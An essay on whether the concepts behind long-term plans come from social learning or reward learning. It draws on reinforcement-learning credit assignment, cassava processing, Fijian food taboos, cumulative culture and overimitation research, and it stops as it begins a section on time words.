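# Social learning and cultural transmission as sources of the concepts people plan with

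## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Social learning is any learning that depends on observing other people or communicating with them. Anthropologists and psychologists call it cultural transmission when it passes knowledge, practices and values from person to person and from one generation to the next. Social learning is usually contrasted with reward learning, in which a person or an animal changes its behaviour according to the rewards and punishments that its own actions bring. A child who avoids a hot stove after touching it has learned from punishment, while a child who avoids it because an older brother said that stoves burn has learned socially. Everyone learns a great deal in both ways, but it is harder to say how much each contributes to planning, because people plan with ideas such as next year, a career, a pension or a healthy diet, and the results of acting on those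 ideas may take decades to arrive.

*Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024) claims that most of the concepts that inform people's long-term plans likely come from "what we've been told or observed from other people" and not from direct experience. The essay, by the pseudonymous writer ErisApprentice, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. It makes this claim in passing while criticizing shard theory, an account of how past rewards build up a person's values. It offers little support beyond noting that people imitate from infancy and take in large amounts of information from others. Both points are true, but a person could learn a great deal from others and still get the particular concepts in her plans from experience. "Most" is also hard to test because nobody has a way of counting the concepts in a plan. A more promising approach is to take one concept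 at a time and ask where it came from, how it reached the person and what her own experience then added.

### A pension and what its owner may have borrowed

A 25-year-old in her first job signs a form that sends 5 per cent of each month's pay into a pension fund, which will pay her an income from the age of 65. We need some idea of what a plan consists of before we can say what she got from other people.

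*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) takes its model of planning from dynamic programming, a standard way for engineers and computer scientists to model decisions. A planner imagines a tree of possible actions and their outcomes. The transition function represents the planner's beliefs about means, giving the probability p that action a in situation x leads to situation y. The reward function represents the planner's ends by giving every outcome a number, which is positive if the planner wants the outcome for its own sake, negative if the planner wants to avoid it, and zero if the planner does not care. In Rigoli and Lennon's example, a child in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. If the chocolate has a value of 10, opening the fridge has an expected value of 9.

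The claim about borrowing could apply to three parts of the young woman's plan. She may have borrowed the concept of retirement, a stage of life in which a person stops working and lives on money set aside earlier. This is only one way to divide up a life, and she could hardly have discovered it by trial and error. She may have borrowed a belief about means, that money paid into a fund at 25 comes back with growth at 65. Or she may have borrowed the goal, and wants to be the sort of person who has a pension, or dreads depending on her children, because the people around her do.

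A person can have one of these without another. A man who thinks pension funds are a swindle has the concept but rejects the belief about means. Someone else may know exactly how a fund works and prefer to spend the money at 30. The concept comes first in one respect, because the reward function assigns values only to outcomes the planner can represent. Nobody can want retirement, or hold beliefs about how to reach it, without some idea of what it is. But this also means that a borrowed concept is weak evidence for a borrowed end. The young woman learned about pensions from other people, but she may want one simply because she dislikes being cold and hungry, which no one had to teach her.

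A person can learn the concepts she plans with from others through several channels. Imitation is copying how another person does something, as when she watches a colleague fill in a form and ticks the same boxes. Testimony is what she hears from others and has not observed herself, such as an uncle's remark that the state pension does not cover his rent. Explicit instruction is deliberate teaching in words or demonstrations, such as a lunchtime seminar on compound interest. The channels overlap, since much of what the seminar leader says is also testimony. Some social learning fits none of them, as when she notices that her grandmother keeps the heating off.

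### Learning the plan from reward alone

If nobody had told or shown her anything, then to reach the plan by reward learning she would have to solve the credit assignment problem, which means working out which earlier action or thought deserves credit for a later reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that every eventual success has a vast number of decisions behind it. This is hard even without a delay of decades. In *social agency*, a post drafted in January 2023, Elias Schmied considers someone who orders a cake a week ahead, and asks how the brain could learn from such a delayed reward that ordering food makes it arrive.

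Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies reward learning in machines; its standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Its usual treatment of delay is a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts for γ times its full size, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on, so that the learner tries to maximise

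r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, explain why programmers accept this. Later rewards are noisy, and shrinking them makes learning steadier. The price is a horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ at 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward that far off has shrunk to about 37 per cent of its size. Rewards several horizons away have almost no influence on what the learner does.

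If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a reward a year away keeps 0.9³⁶⁵ of its value, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The pension is forty years away, so it keeps far less.

| Discount factor per day | Horizon | Value left after 1 year | Value left after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 10⁻⁶⁶⁸ |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 2.6% | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 69% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 days | 96% | 23% |

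One could fairly object that a discount factor of 0.9 favours the conclusion. At 0.9999 a day, a loss of less than 4 per cent a year, the pension keeps nearly a quarter of its value. Discounting alone therefore proves only that an impatient learner could not learn to save for old age from reward, not that nobody could.

Patient learners have a different problem with noise. Hung and colleagues built a task in which a simulated agent first had to search a small maze for a coloured square, then spent 30 seconds collecting apples, and at the end earned a reward for picking out the square of the same colour. When the apples had no value, agents with discount factors (γ) close enough to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth a point and the number of apples varied at random, an agent with a γ of 0.998 still learned, but more slowly. When the researchers raised the variance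 of the apple rewards while keeping the average the same, performance collapsed, because the agent could no longer separate the effect of its search from the random variation in apple rewards. The apples in this task lasted only 30 seconds, whereas someone who signs the pension form goes through forty years of wages, illnesses, friendships and holidays before the first payment, nearly all of them unrelated to the form.

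Reward learning usually copes with noise through repetition, but a person retires only once. How much that matters depends on how much an animal can learn from one reward, which may be more than theorists used to assume. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone came before a sip of sugar water. Mice rewarded about once a minute needed 94 pairings of tone and sugar on average. Mice rewarded every ten minutes needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. If the number of pairings had kept falling in proportion to the time between rewards, mice rewarded once an hour would have needed 1.3, but they needed 3.6. Mice therefore learned more from each reward when rewards were rarer, but not so much more that we can assume one retirement would be enough. The sugar also followed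 the tone by little more than a second in every group, so the experiment did not test rewards that come long after the cue.

Hung and colleagues' own remedy was to give their program a memory. When a reward arrives, the program retrieves a stored record of an early event and credits the early action directly, without passing the credit through everything in between. People can do something similar. A pensioner of 66 can remember signing a form at 25 and be glad she did. But her career is over by then, so the lesson is useful only to a younger person who hears it from her.

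### The reply from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a good answer to a lot of this. A learner need not connect the form directly to the pension, because value can pass back through the steps in between. The rule for doing so goes by the name of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R + γV(s′)

The value of being in a situation s is its immediate reward, R, plus the discounted value of the next situation, s′. Once being 65 with a full fund has a high value, so does being 64 with a nearly full one, and so on back to the form. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that if a learner starts with arbitrary guesses and applies this rule repeatedly, the guesses are guaranteed to approach the true values.

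Brains seem to do this kind of arithmetic. The experiments in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* found that circuitry linking dopamine neurons to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, computes roughly the difference between the discounted value of the present moment and the value of the moment before. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, trained rats on tones that promised sugar after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds, and found that neighbouring parts of the brain discounted the wait at different rates. This counts against any calculation with a single γ, including the one above, though the experiment tested no delay longer than 12 seconds.

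Passing value backwards still requires repetition. In the simplest version of the method, value moves back one step with each run through the sequence, so a worker who treats each year as one step would have to retire forty times before any value reached the form. A computer program can simulate as many working lives as needed. *Heterogeneous Retirement Savings Strategy Selection with Reinforcement Learning* (Ozhamaratli and Barucca, 2023) describes simulated agents that learned how much to save and how to invest it in an artificial economy where incomes varied by age and occupation.

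The better reply is that people have a model of the world. Someone with a transition function can imagine the next forty years, apply the Bellman equation to the imagined situations and sign the form without ever having retired. (Schmied doubts that people plan this way, but the argument here assumes for now that they do.) A model can also reduce the discounting, which passing value backward cannot do by itself. As long as the steps are days, the form's share of the pension's value is 10⁻⁶⁶⁸, however the learner computes it. Mohebi and colleagues point out that if the brain discounts once for every change of state, then fewer changes mean slower discounting. "Pay in, let the fund grow, retire, draw an income" has only three transitions, so the form's share would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. Whether people discount per step in this way when they think about old age is an open question. If they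 do, a coarse concept like retirement gives the far future weight in the plan as well as a name.

So the reply succeeds, and the argument about reward becomes an argument about where the model's concepts came from. She could have formed some of them from her own experience. She has noticed that old people tire, and as a child she may have saved up for a bicycle. A thoughtful person could get from there to the idea of saving for old age. She could not get to the fund, the tax relief or the age of 65, which are facts about institutions, and institutions change. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) recount in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* that access to pensions that promise a set benefit began to fall in the United States in the late 1970s, while more workers gained access to plans in which they make their own contributions and investment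 choices. A young worker there needs ideas that her grandfather, with a company pension, did not need.

### What would count as evidence

The best way to test whether people get a concept from others is to compare people who face the same world but have heard different things about it. If new employees at one firm, on the same pay, think about retirement only after somebody has explained it to them, they got the concept from others. It would count against borrowing if some of them arrived at the idea unprompted, or if groups with no contact repeatedly came up with it. Comparisons between whole societies are less informative, because a society without the concept of a pension generally has no pensions, and people can't learn from reward about something that doesn't exist where they live. Pension membership figures are also poor evidence. Under automatic enrolment, employers sign workers up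 unless they opt out, so a 25-year-old can have a pension without ever having planned for one.

To test where beliefs about means come from, a researcher can hold the payoffs fixed and vary what people are told. If behaviour follows the message, testimony is influencing it; if people who were told different things converge as they see their own results, experience is correcting the testimony. Experience does have some effect. In *Reinforcement Learning and Savings Behavior*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2009) found that American investors who had earned high or steady returns in their workplace savings accounts later raised their savings rate more than investors with less rewarding results. They judged that the investors were extrapolating too much from personal luck. But all of these people already had accounts, so reward only adjusted how much they saved within a plan they had got from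 somewhere else.

In *An experiment on the impacts of experiential investment advice*, Ridinger, Sundali and colleagues (2026) directly varied the advice people received. Their participants, mostly students, divided money between a safe asset and a risky one over thirty simulated years. Everyone in the second cohort saw the same historical statistics and then experienced the same returns, taken from the American stock market between 1951 and 1980 and shuffled. The only difference was a few lines of advice from an earlier cohort, which the researchers had chosen to be either encouraging or discouraging. Participants who read encouraging advice put an average of 49 per cent of their money into the risky asset, compared with 30 per cent for those who read discouraging advice. Controlling for characteristics such as age, sex and education narrowed the gap to between 13 and 15 points. The gap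 appeared in the first year and stayed about as wide until the end. This is good evidence that testimony can keep influencing people's choices even as they gain experience of their own, at least over an hour in a laboratory with small stakes. We can learn little from it about the concept of investing, which the instructions supplied to both groups.

Ends are the hardest to test. We would have evidence that a person borrowed an end if she came to want something after seeing others pursue it, without being rewarded herself, and went on wanting it when it led to nothing further. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment with children aged three to five who at first did no better on a task when a correct answer earned them a plastic disc. After they watched other children receive discs, the prospect of a disc improved their performance. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this to mean that the children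 inferred that their peers wanted discs and came to want them too. But the result as they describe it could also be explained by the children concluding that discs must be useful for something, which would make the disc a means.

The investment experiment has the same difficulty. Advice might work by changing what people expect of the risky asset, which belongs to the transition function, or by changing how much they mind a loss, which belongs to the reward function. In the first experiment, Ridinger and colleagues found that advice worked partly by changing expectations, and they detected no effect through attitudes to risk. In a second, with 153 new participants and advice from two earlier cohorts, the gap was wider, 59 per cent against 34, but expectations did not differ significantly. There were signs of an effect through attitudes to risk, but they disappeared once the analysis controlled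 for age, sex, education and experience. The way risk attitude was measured may be part of the problem. One question asked participants to rate how risky the asset was to them from 1 to 5, and a person could give a high number because they feared losing or just because they expected the price to swing.

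## Cassava processing and the copying of unexplained steps

A recipe is a simple plan, and one whose steps have no visible purpose is a good place to look for beliefs about means that people could not have learned from reward. A popular example is bitter cassava, a starchy root also called manioc. It grows well in poor soil, and insects mostly leave it alone because it releases cyanide when they bite it. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe to eat. He concludes that people often do better to copy a practice faithfully than to rely on their own understanding of it. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of his chapter with some philosophical objections.

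### What the steps do to the cyanide

Cassava root holds its cyanide in a compound called linamarin, which stays harmless until cell damage exposes it to an enzyme that releases the cyanide. The Conversation's *Cassava* describes how Amazonian cooks trigger this release by shredding the root on a board studded with fish teeth or rock chips, or nowadays on a rough sheet of tin. Shredding breaks the cells much as chewing would, but the cyanide escapes into the air instead of entering the stomach. Rinsing and squeezing wash out more of the poison, and drying or cooking removes much of what remains.

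The Tukanoan method takes several days. The women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, the starch and the fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the starch and fibre to sit for two more days before baking them into bread. Henrich reports that this work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

*Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* gives measurements for two kinds of Brazilian flour, "water" and "dry". These are different foods from Tukanoan bread, but the cooks use some of the same steps. Only the makers of "water" flour soak the roots before grinding them.

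| Stage | Dry flour, cyanide in mg/kg | Water flour, cyanide in mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Raw root | 160 | 321 |
| After 1 day of soaking | – | 297 |
| After 4 days of soaking | – | 64 |
| After grinding | 149 | 50 |
| After pressing | 68 | 36 |
| Finished flour | 5 | 9 |

The international limit for cassava flour is 10 mg/kg, according to *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* (2026). Both flours fall below it only at the last stage. Soaking removes almost none of the poison in the first day but most of it within four days, so a cook who judged soaking by the first day would give it up.

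Boiling cassava root, the obvious shortcut, leaves much of the cyanide behind. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization describes tests on fairly mild roots with 63 mg/kg of cyanide, about a tenth of it free and the rest bound in compounds such as linamarin. Boiling small pieces for 25 minutes removed over 90 per cent of the free cyanide but only 55 per cent of the bound cyanide, leaving about 26 mg/kg. If the same proportions held for a bitter root with 300 mg/kg, roughly 125 mg/kg would remain. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* suggests that boiling works poorly because heat disables the enzymes that would otherwise break the compounds down.

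### Why skipping a step looks sensible

Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides to drop the steps that seem unnecessary. She supposes the work is meant to remove the bitter taste, tries a shorter method, and finds that it removes the taste too. She now has more time for her children, and at first nobody falls ill. Years or decades later, members of her family develop goitres, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs.

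This is a harder credit assignment problem than the pension, because the short method gives her free hours every day, while the harm appears so late that she would have to trace it back through thousands of meals. She has probably never seen cyanide poisoning, because the full method works. She cannot rely on taste either, since Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, note that cyanide does serious harm over time in amounts too small to taste. Diet makes the cause even harder to identify. The FAO links cassava poisoning mainly to diets that lack the amino acids the body needs to clear cyanide, so a family that ate plenty of fish might take the same shortcut and stay well.

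A 1981 epidemic of paralysis in Mozambique shows how people can keep following a rule without having seen the reason for it. Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor working there, recounts in *Factfulness* that everyone knew cassava needed three days of processing, and that nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned by it. Then a terrible harvest pushed up the price. Farmers sold all the cassava they had processed, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field, and many became paralysed.

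Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that cassava processing depends on faith. Unprocessed roots taste bitter and make people violently sick, so the early, laborious steps have obvious benefits. Henrich's only explanation for the two days of waiting that follow is trust in tradition. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose fieldwork Henrich relies on, whether waiting affected the taste. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread. A woman who skipped the wait would therefore notice the difference at the next meal. Dufour also described the last steps as taking time but not effort.

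This is a strong objection because it supplies the quick reward that Henrich says is missing. But it doesn't explain why Tukanoans like sour bread, and Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may have come to like it because everyone around them made it that way. They propose giving both kinds of bread to people from several cultures to see whether the preference is general. A comparison in the FAO chapter suggests that it varies. Settlers from Brazil brought the technique for making coarse cassava meal to West Africa in the early 1800s. West Africans let the grated root ferment for longer and prefer the sour result, while the Brazilian meal lacks that flavour. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, add that Tukanoan women choose between varieties of cassava mainly by the food they intend to make. So the women seem to plan with an idea of good bread, and the bread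 happens to be safe. If they learned from other people what good bread tastes like, they borrowed a goal as well as a method, and they keep using the method because they can taste that it makes good bread.

### Fish that pregnant women avoid

The women who observe food taboos on Yasawa Island in Fiji give up food they like, so taste can't explain the taboos. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied three villages there where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some large fish carry ciguatera, a toxin that builds up along the food chain, and 58 per cent of the adults interviewed had been poisoned at least once. The toxin can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. When Henrich and Henrich asked women about 17 foods, over 87 per cent said that the five toxic kinds on the list (moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle) were forbidden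 in pregnancy. Fewer than 5 per cent named staples such as yams and cassava.

Women remembered fewer poisonings from pregnancy and breastfeeding, when the taboos applied. Across 75 women and 269 pregnancies, the rate was 7 per cent a year in ordinary adult life, 4.3 per cent in pregnancy and 2.7 per cent while breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something else about pregnancy could explain the drop. Almost every woman observed the main taboos, so the researchers had no group of women who broke them for comparison.

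Women spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. Over those 7.4 years, a woman would have about 0.52 poisonings at the ordinary rate, against 0.24 at the rates women reported. The taboos therefore prevent roughly a quarter of one poisoning in a lifetime, which is too small a benefit for a woman to detect from her own case. She can learn from experience that moray eel sometimes makes people ill, but she can hardly learn from it to avoid eel only when she is pregnant.

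When the researchers asked 44 women how they had learned the taboos, most named mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders, and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned direct experience or observation, and all of those had also learned from other people. Self-reports can mislead, since people forget where they learned things, but these fit what we would expect from the poisoning rates.

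Henrich recalls in *The Secret of Our Success* that many women could give no reason for the prohibition, while others said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin or that eating moray would give it smelly joints. The women learned the prohibition through testimony, because nobody can learn one just by watching people not eat things. What they learned is also closer to a concept than a cassava recipe is. They call the forbidden fish *ika tava*, a phrase an ethnographer also recorded at the other end of the Fijian islands in the early 1930s. It groups together a turtle, an eel and a shark, which don't look alike, and a woman uses it to plan what she will eat over the next two years.

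Women also extended the category by their own reasoning, sometimes wrongly. A minority avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless. In a separate exercise, villagers judged freshwater eels much more similar to morays than to any other animal listed. The women who avoided them agreed slightly less with the village consensus about the other foods (87 per cent against 93). Henrich and Henrich suspect that these women had heard conflicting or unclear things about freshwater eels and reasoned by analogy with morays. Villagers also expect social or supernatural sanctions for breaking a taboo, and fear of these may help keep the rules in force. A woman could want to avoid shark because of what her neighbours would say, whatever she believes about sharks.

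### How a practice can improve without an inventor

If nobody could have worked out the cassava method or the taboos from personal experience, they must have built up gradually. Researchers call this process cumulative culture. People learn facts and techniques from one another and refine them over generations, until the result is beyond what any one person could have devised. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use cumulative culture to explain human success. The main rival theory, the "cognitive niche", is that people live almost everywhere on Earth because they can reason out how each new place works. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reply that local techniques are too intricate to reason out, and that able newcomers have died in places where the inhabitants lived well, as Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting illustrates. They think people adapt by inheriting solutions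 and occasionally improving them. Because learners can't check most of what they inherit, evolution favoured learners who trusted it.

Henrich and Henrich, in the electronic supplement to the Fijian paper, describe a simple version of how this could work. Suppose that a place offers twenty foods besides the staple, ten good and ten harmful. Each good food a person eats makes her healthier and raises the chance that others will copy her by an amount *e*, and each harmful one lowers it by an amount *a*. Someone who eats *g* of the good foods and *h* of the harmful ones is copied with a probability of

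base rate + *eg* − *ah*

Other things being equal, the population moves over generations towards eating all ten good foods and avoiding all ten harmful ones. No one has to know what each food does, because people copy a successful woman's whole diet.

This could be very slow. Suppose that people who eat one harmful food are copied 5 per cent less often than people who avoid it. The ratio of avoiders to eaters then grows by a factor of 1/0.95 in each generation, and avoidance takes about 86 generations to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of the population. At 25 years a generation, that is more than 2,000 years. If the disadvantage is 20 per cent, it takes about 20 generations, or 500 years. Peoples of the Americas have relied on bitter cassava for thousands of years, so there was probably enough time. A pension scheme or a new diet cannot have developed in this way, because both have changed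 too much within a single lifetime.

The process also requires people to copy the right models. When Henrich and Henrich asked villagers to name the wise women, 61 people were nominated at least once and one woman received 60 nominations. Older women and women known for their knowledge of medicinal plants received more nominations. But this doesn't tell us whether the wise women held better taboos than anyone else, and with such a strong consensus there was little variation left to test. The Fijian evidence is therefore good on how the taboos pass from person to person but weak on how they arose. As the University of Notre Dame essay objects, this kind of selection also doesn't particularly favour true beliefs. A mother who follows a taboo because she believes in smelly joints gets the same protection as one who follows it because she has read about ciguatera.

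*Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) reports computer simulations in which social learning took hold reliably only among agents of middling individual ability. Less capable agents gave cues too unreliable to be worth following, and more capable ones had little need of each other. So a population needs some individual competence before copying is useful. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, put more weight on society, arguing that hunter-gatherers' habit of moving between camps and living with unrelated people created the conditions in which innovation, teaching and faithful copying evolved.

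### A wheel that got faster and bows that people partly understand

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi (2019) tested whether a device can improve without its makers understanding how it works. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a short track as fast as possible by sliding weights along its four spokes. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin up, and an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start. People took part in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, and everyone after the first started with their predecessor's last two designs and the speeds of those designs. Afterwards, participants predicted which wheel in a pair would be faster.

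The wheels sped up considerably along the chains, but the later participants predicted no better than the first ones. In a second set of chains, people could also write down a theory for the next person, but this didn't improve overall understanding either. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited one tended to explore that factor and overlook the other. Someone else's explanation can narrow what a learner tries, which is one reason to be careful about treating testimony as better than plain copying.

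*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak et al., 2021) repeated part of the experiment and got a different result, with understanding growing along with the speed of the wheel. The researchers concluded that people reason about the devices they inherit and that this reasoning contributes to the improvement. Both results can be right, because the original claim was only that understanding is unnecessary, and one set of chains in which wheels improved without it is enough to support that. Showing that traditional techniques usually develop this way would take more evidence.

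The wheel is also a poor match for cassava in a way that neither team's result addresses. Everyone who rolled the wheel saw its speed within seconds, so even a participant with no theory could keep the faster design and drop the slower one. Participants could therefore improve the wheel through reward learning, while social learning passed on the best design. A cassava processor gets no such feedback about chronic poisoning. The experiment supports the claim that people can improve a thing without understanding it, but it provides little evidence about whether they can improve it without feedback.

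For *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) asked Hadza men in Tanzania, who hunt with bows they make themselves, how changes to a bow's design would affect it. They compared the answers with what engineers know about bows. The men understood some of the mechanics and trade-offs but not others. They were therefore not copying blindly, but they knew too little to have derived the whole design themselves. Bow makers see the results of their choices quickly, which makes it easier to learn how the design works. People probably have less causal knowledge of practices whose results take years to appear.

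### Copying steps that visibly do nothing

Henrich supports his claim about trust with laboratory work on overimitation. Horner and Whiten (2005) first observed it when they compared young chimpanzees with three- and four-year-old children from British nurseries. A demonstrator used a tool to get a reward out of a box through a series of actions, some of which were unnecessary. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children copied the unnecessary actions. When it was transparent and they could see that those actions had no effect, the chimpanzees mostly dropped them, but the children kept copying them. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023), a review otherwise critical of claims about human uniqueness, also concludes that there is no good evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant.

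Adults also copy needless steps. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate, posing as a visitor, open it with some needless steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every needless step when their turn came, although they did not know they were in an experiment and nobody had asked them to copy.

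For some years overimitation looked universal. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010) tested San children in Botswana and South Africa, aged 2 to 13 with an average of 5.5, and found that they overimitated about as much as children in Brisbane. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, doubted that this settled the question, because the San communities had lived for decades under heavy Western influence. They tested Aka hunter-gatherers and neighbouring Ngandu farmers in the rainforest of the Central African Republic.

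Berl and Hewlett used a transparent box about 15 centimetres across, with a piece of bubble gum behind a door at the front. A man from the participant's community tapped the right side, tapped the left side, slid open a door on top and poked a tool against a barrier inside. None of this could affect the gum. He then opened the front door and took out the gum. He showed the sequence three times and said "Your turn." Nineteen Aka children, 20 Ngandu children and 10 Aka adults saw the demonstration, and others received the box without a demonstration. Berl and Hewlett then counted how many of those who got the gum had skipped every needless step, and compared the results with earlier data from Britain.

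| Group | Average age | Share who skipped the needless steps | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aka children | 5.4 | 60% | 32–84% |
| Ngandu children | 5.4 | 15% | 2–45% |
| Aka adults | 28 | 11% | 0–48% |
| British toddlers | 1.9 | 67% | 38–88% |
| British toddlers | 2.5 | 50% | 25–75% |
| British children | 3.6 | 0% | 0–21% |
| British children | 5.4 | 0% | 0–21% |

The first two percentages come from only 15 Aka and 13 Ngandu children. The two groups differed reliably in the share of pokes aimed at the wrong hole, but not in the number of needless actions. The British studies classified children by their main approach, while Berl and Hewlett counted a child as imitating after a single needless action. This looser criterion should have made the Aka children look more imitative than the British method would have, so it can't explain the gap between them and the British children.

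Berl and Hewlett suggest that Aka children grow up among equals and are free to do largely as they like, while the Ngandu go to school and stress respect for elders. The demonstrator's identity certainly seems to matter. They originally planned to have a Ngandu man demonstrate for the Aka, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined to take part out of deference to him. Western children also overimitate less when the demonstrator is their own age or younger. Another suggestion is that the objects around Aka children mostly work in ways they can see, whereas a Western toy may light up when someone presses a button, which gives a child good reason to copy before understanding how it works.

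Researchers still disagree about why people copy needless steps. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017), which found that boys copied them more than girls across cultures, describes one explanation as "causal confusion": children assume that a deliberate action must do something, so they borrow a belief about means. Others think children copy to fit in, or because they take the sequence to be the proper way to do the task, which would make what they borrow closer to an end. Reports that people copy when they are alone, and even after instructions not to, count somewhat against a simple wish to please the demonstrator. However, confusion alone does not easily explain the influence of age and status. Both motives probably operate, and researchers cannot distinguish them using a transparent box.

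The cassava argument does not depend on the answer. People learning to process cassava can't see what two days of waiting does, so their situation resembles the opaque box, where even chimpanzees copied every step. Aka children who skip a step they can see is useless might still copy one whose purpose is hidden. So the Aka result damages the claim that childhood overimitation is a universal human trait, and with it the idea that culture requires overimitation. It does much less harm to the claim that people copy steps they cannot evaluate.

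### Who teaches the children of foragers

The step from copying to planning also depends on how much adults explain. Henrich and Henrich judged in 2010 that active teaching appears rarely in accounts of small-scale societies and may not have been important in ancestral environments. Later work gives teaching a larger role. Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter-gatherer infancy*, examined video of Aka infants and found several kinds of teaching before the children could talk much. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as teaching. Most biologists' definitions would include an Aka parent handing an infant a small digging stick and guiding its hand, but an anthropologist looking for lessons would not count it.

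*How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017), a review of 58 publications, describes how the mix of ways children learn changes with age. Parents take infants along on foraging trips and give them toy versions of tools. Younger children then learn mostly by playing, watching and joining in with groups of children of various ages, and by the end of middle childhood most are good at collecting food. Direct teaching by adults becomes important in adolescence, for hard skills such as hunting and making complex tools. This may help explain why the Aka adults copied the needless steps much more than the children did. People may copy more faithfully as they move on to techniques that they can't work out by looking, although a sample of ten adults is too small to show this.

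Practice plays a large part at every age. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) argues that learning is rarely purely social or purely individual, and that trial and error works best within arrangements that other people provide, such as an apprenticeship. A boy with a toy bow learns from his own misses how hard to pull, but other people chose the bow and the target and gave him the idea that he should grow up to hunt. Most of the ideas in his plans can come from others even if explicit instruction is uncommon, because adults can shape what he practises without explaining anything.

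### Whether people have to learn to imitate

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that people are born able to imitate. This bears on one of the arguments that most planning concepts come from others, which was that people imitate from infancy. *Grist and mills* separates what people learn from others (the grist) from the mental processes that let them learn it (the mills), and proposes that culture supplies both. Reading is the clearest example. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading, yet literate adults have a patch of the visual brain that responds to written words so reliably that the response could be mistaken for an instinct.

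Heyes argues that social learning uses the same associative processes as learning from the physical world. Animals that are good at one tend to be good at the other, and even solitary species such as the common octopus can learn by watching. People can learn to fear a blue square by receiving electric shocks when it appears, or by watching someone else wince when it does. Both kinds of fear learning show blocking, in which a learner who already has one good signal of a shock learns little about a second signal that appears alongside it. On this account, learning is social because people attend to one another, and experience can strengthen or weaken that tendency. For instance, people learn from results how far to trust an adviser, using the same kind of error correction that they use for other cues.

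Heyes proposes that infants learn to imitate by connecting the sight of an action with the feel of doing it. For example, a baby who smiles will often see a parent smile back. The theory predicts that newborns should not imitate, because they haven't yet had this experience. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 infants over their first nine weeks and found no evidence that they copied facial expressions or gestures, contrary to well-known reports from the 1970s. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) describes a rival theory, natural pedagogy, which holds that infants are innately ready to learn from people who look straight at them and use the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. A baby could have that readiness without being able to copy a facial expression, so the newborn study doesn't refute natural pedagogy.

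If Heyes is right, social learning and learning from one's own experience are less distinct than they first appear, because experience, including some reward, helps build the ability to learn from others. A parent's smile, for example, may help a child learn to copy. But the smile contains no information about cassava, and a girl learning to process it still has to learn from someone else how long the starch should sit.

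## Time words, calendars and counting

A Tukanoan woman who leaves her starch for two days can keep track by watching the sun come up twice. Plans that cover a season or a working life need longer measures, and people in industrial societies make these plans with weeks, years and numbers. Babies have some sense of time and quantity before they can talk. A child might therefore work out the idea of "next year" alone and need other people only to learn the words for it.

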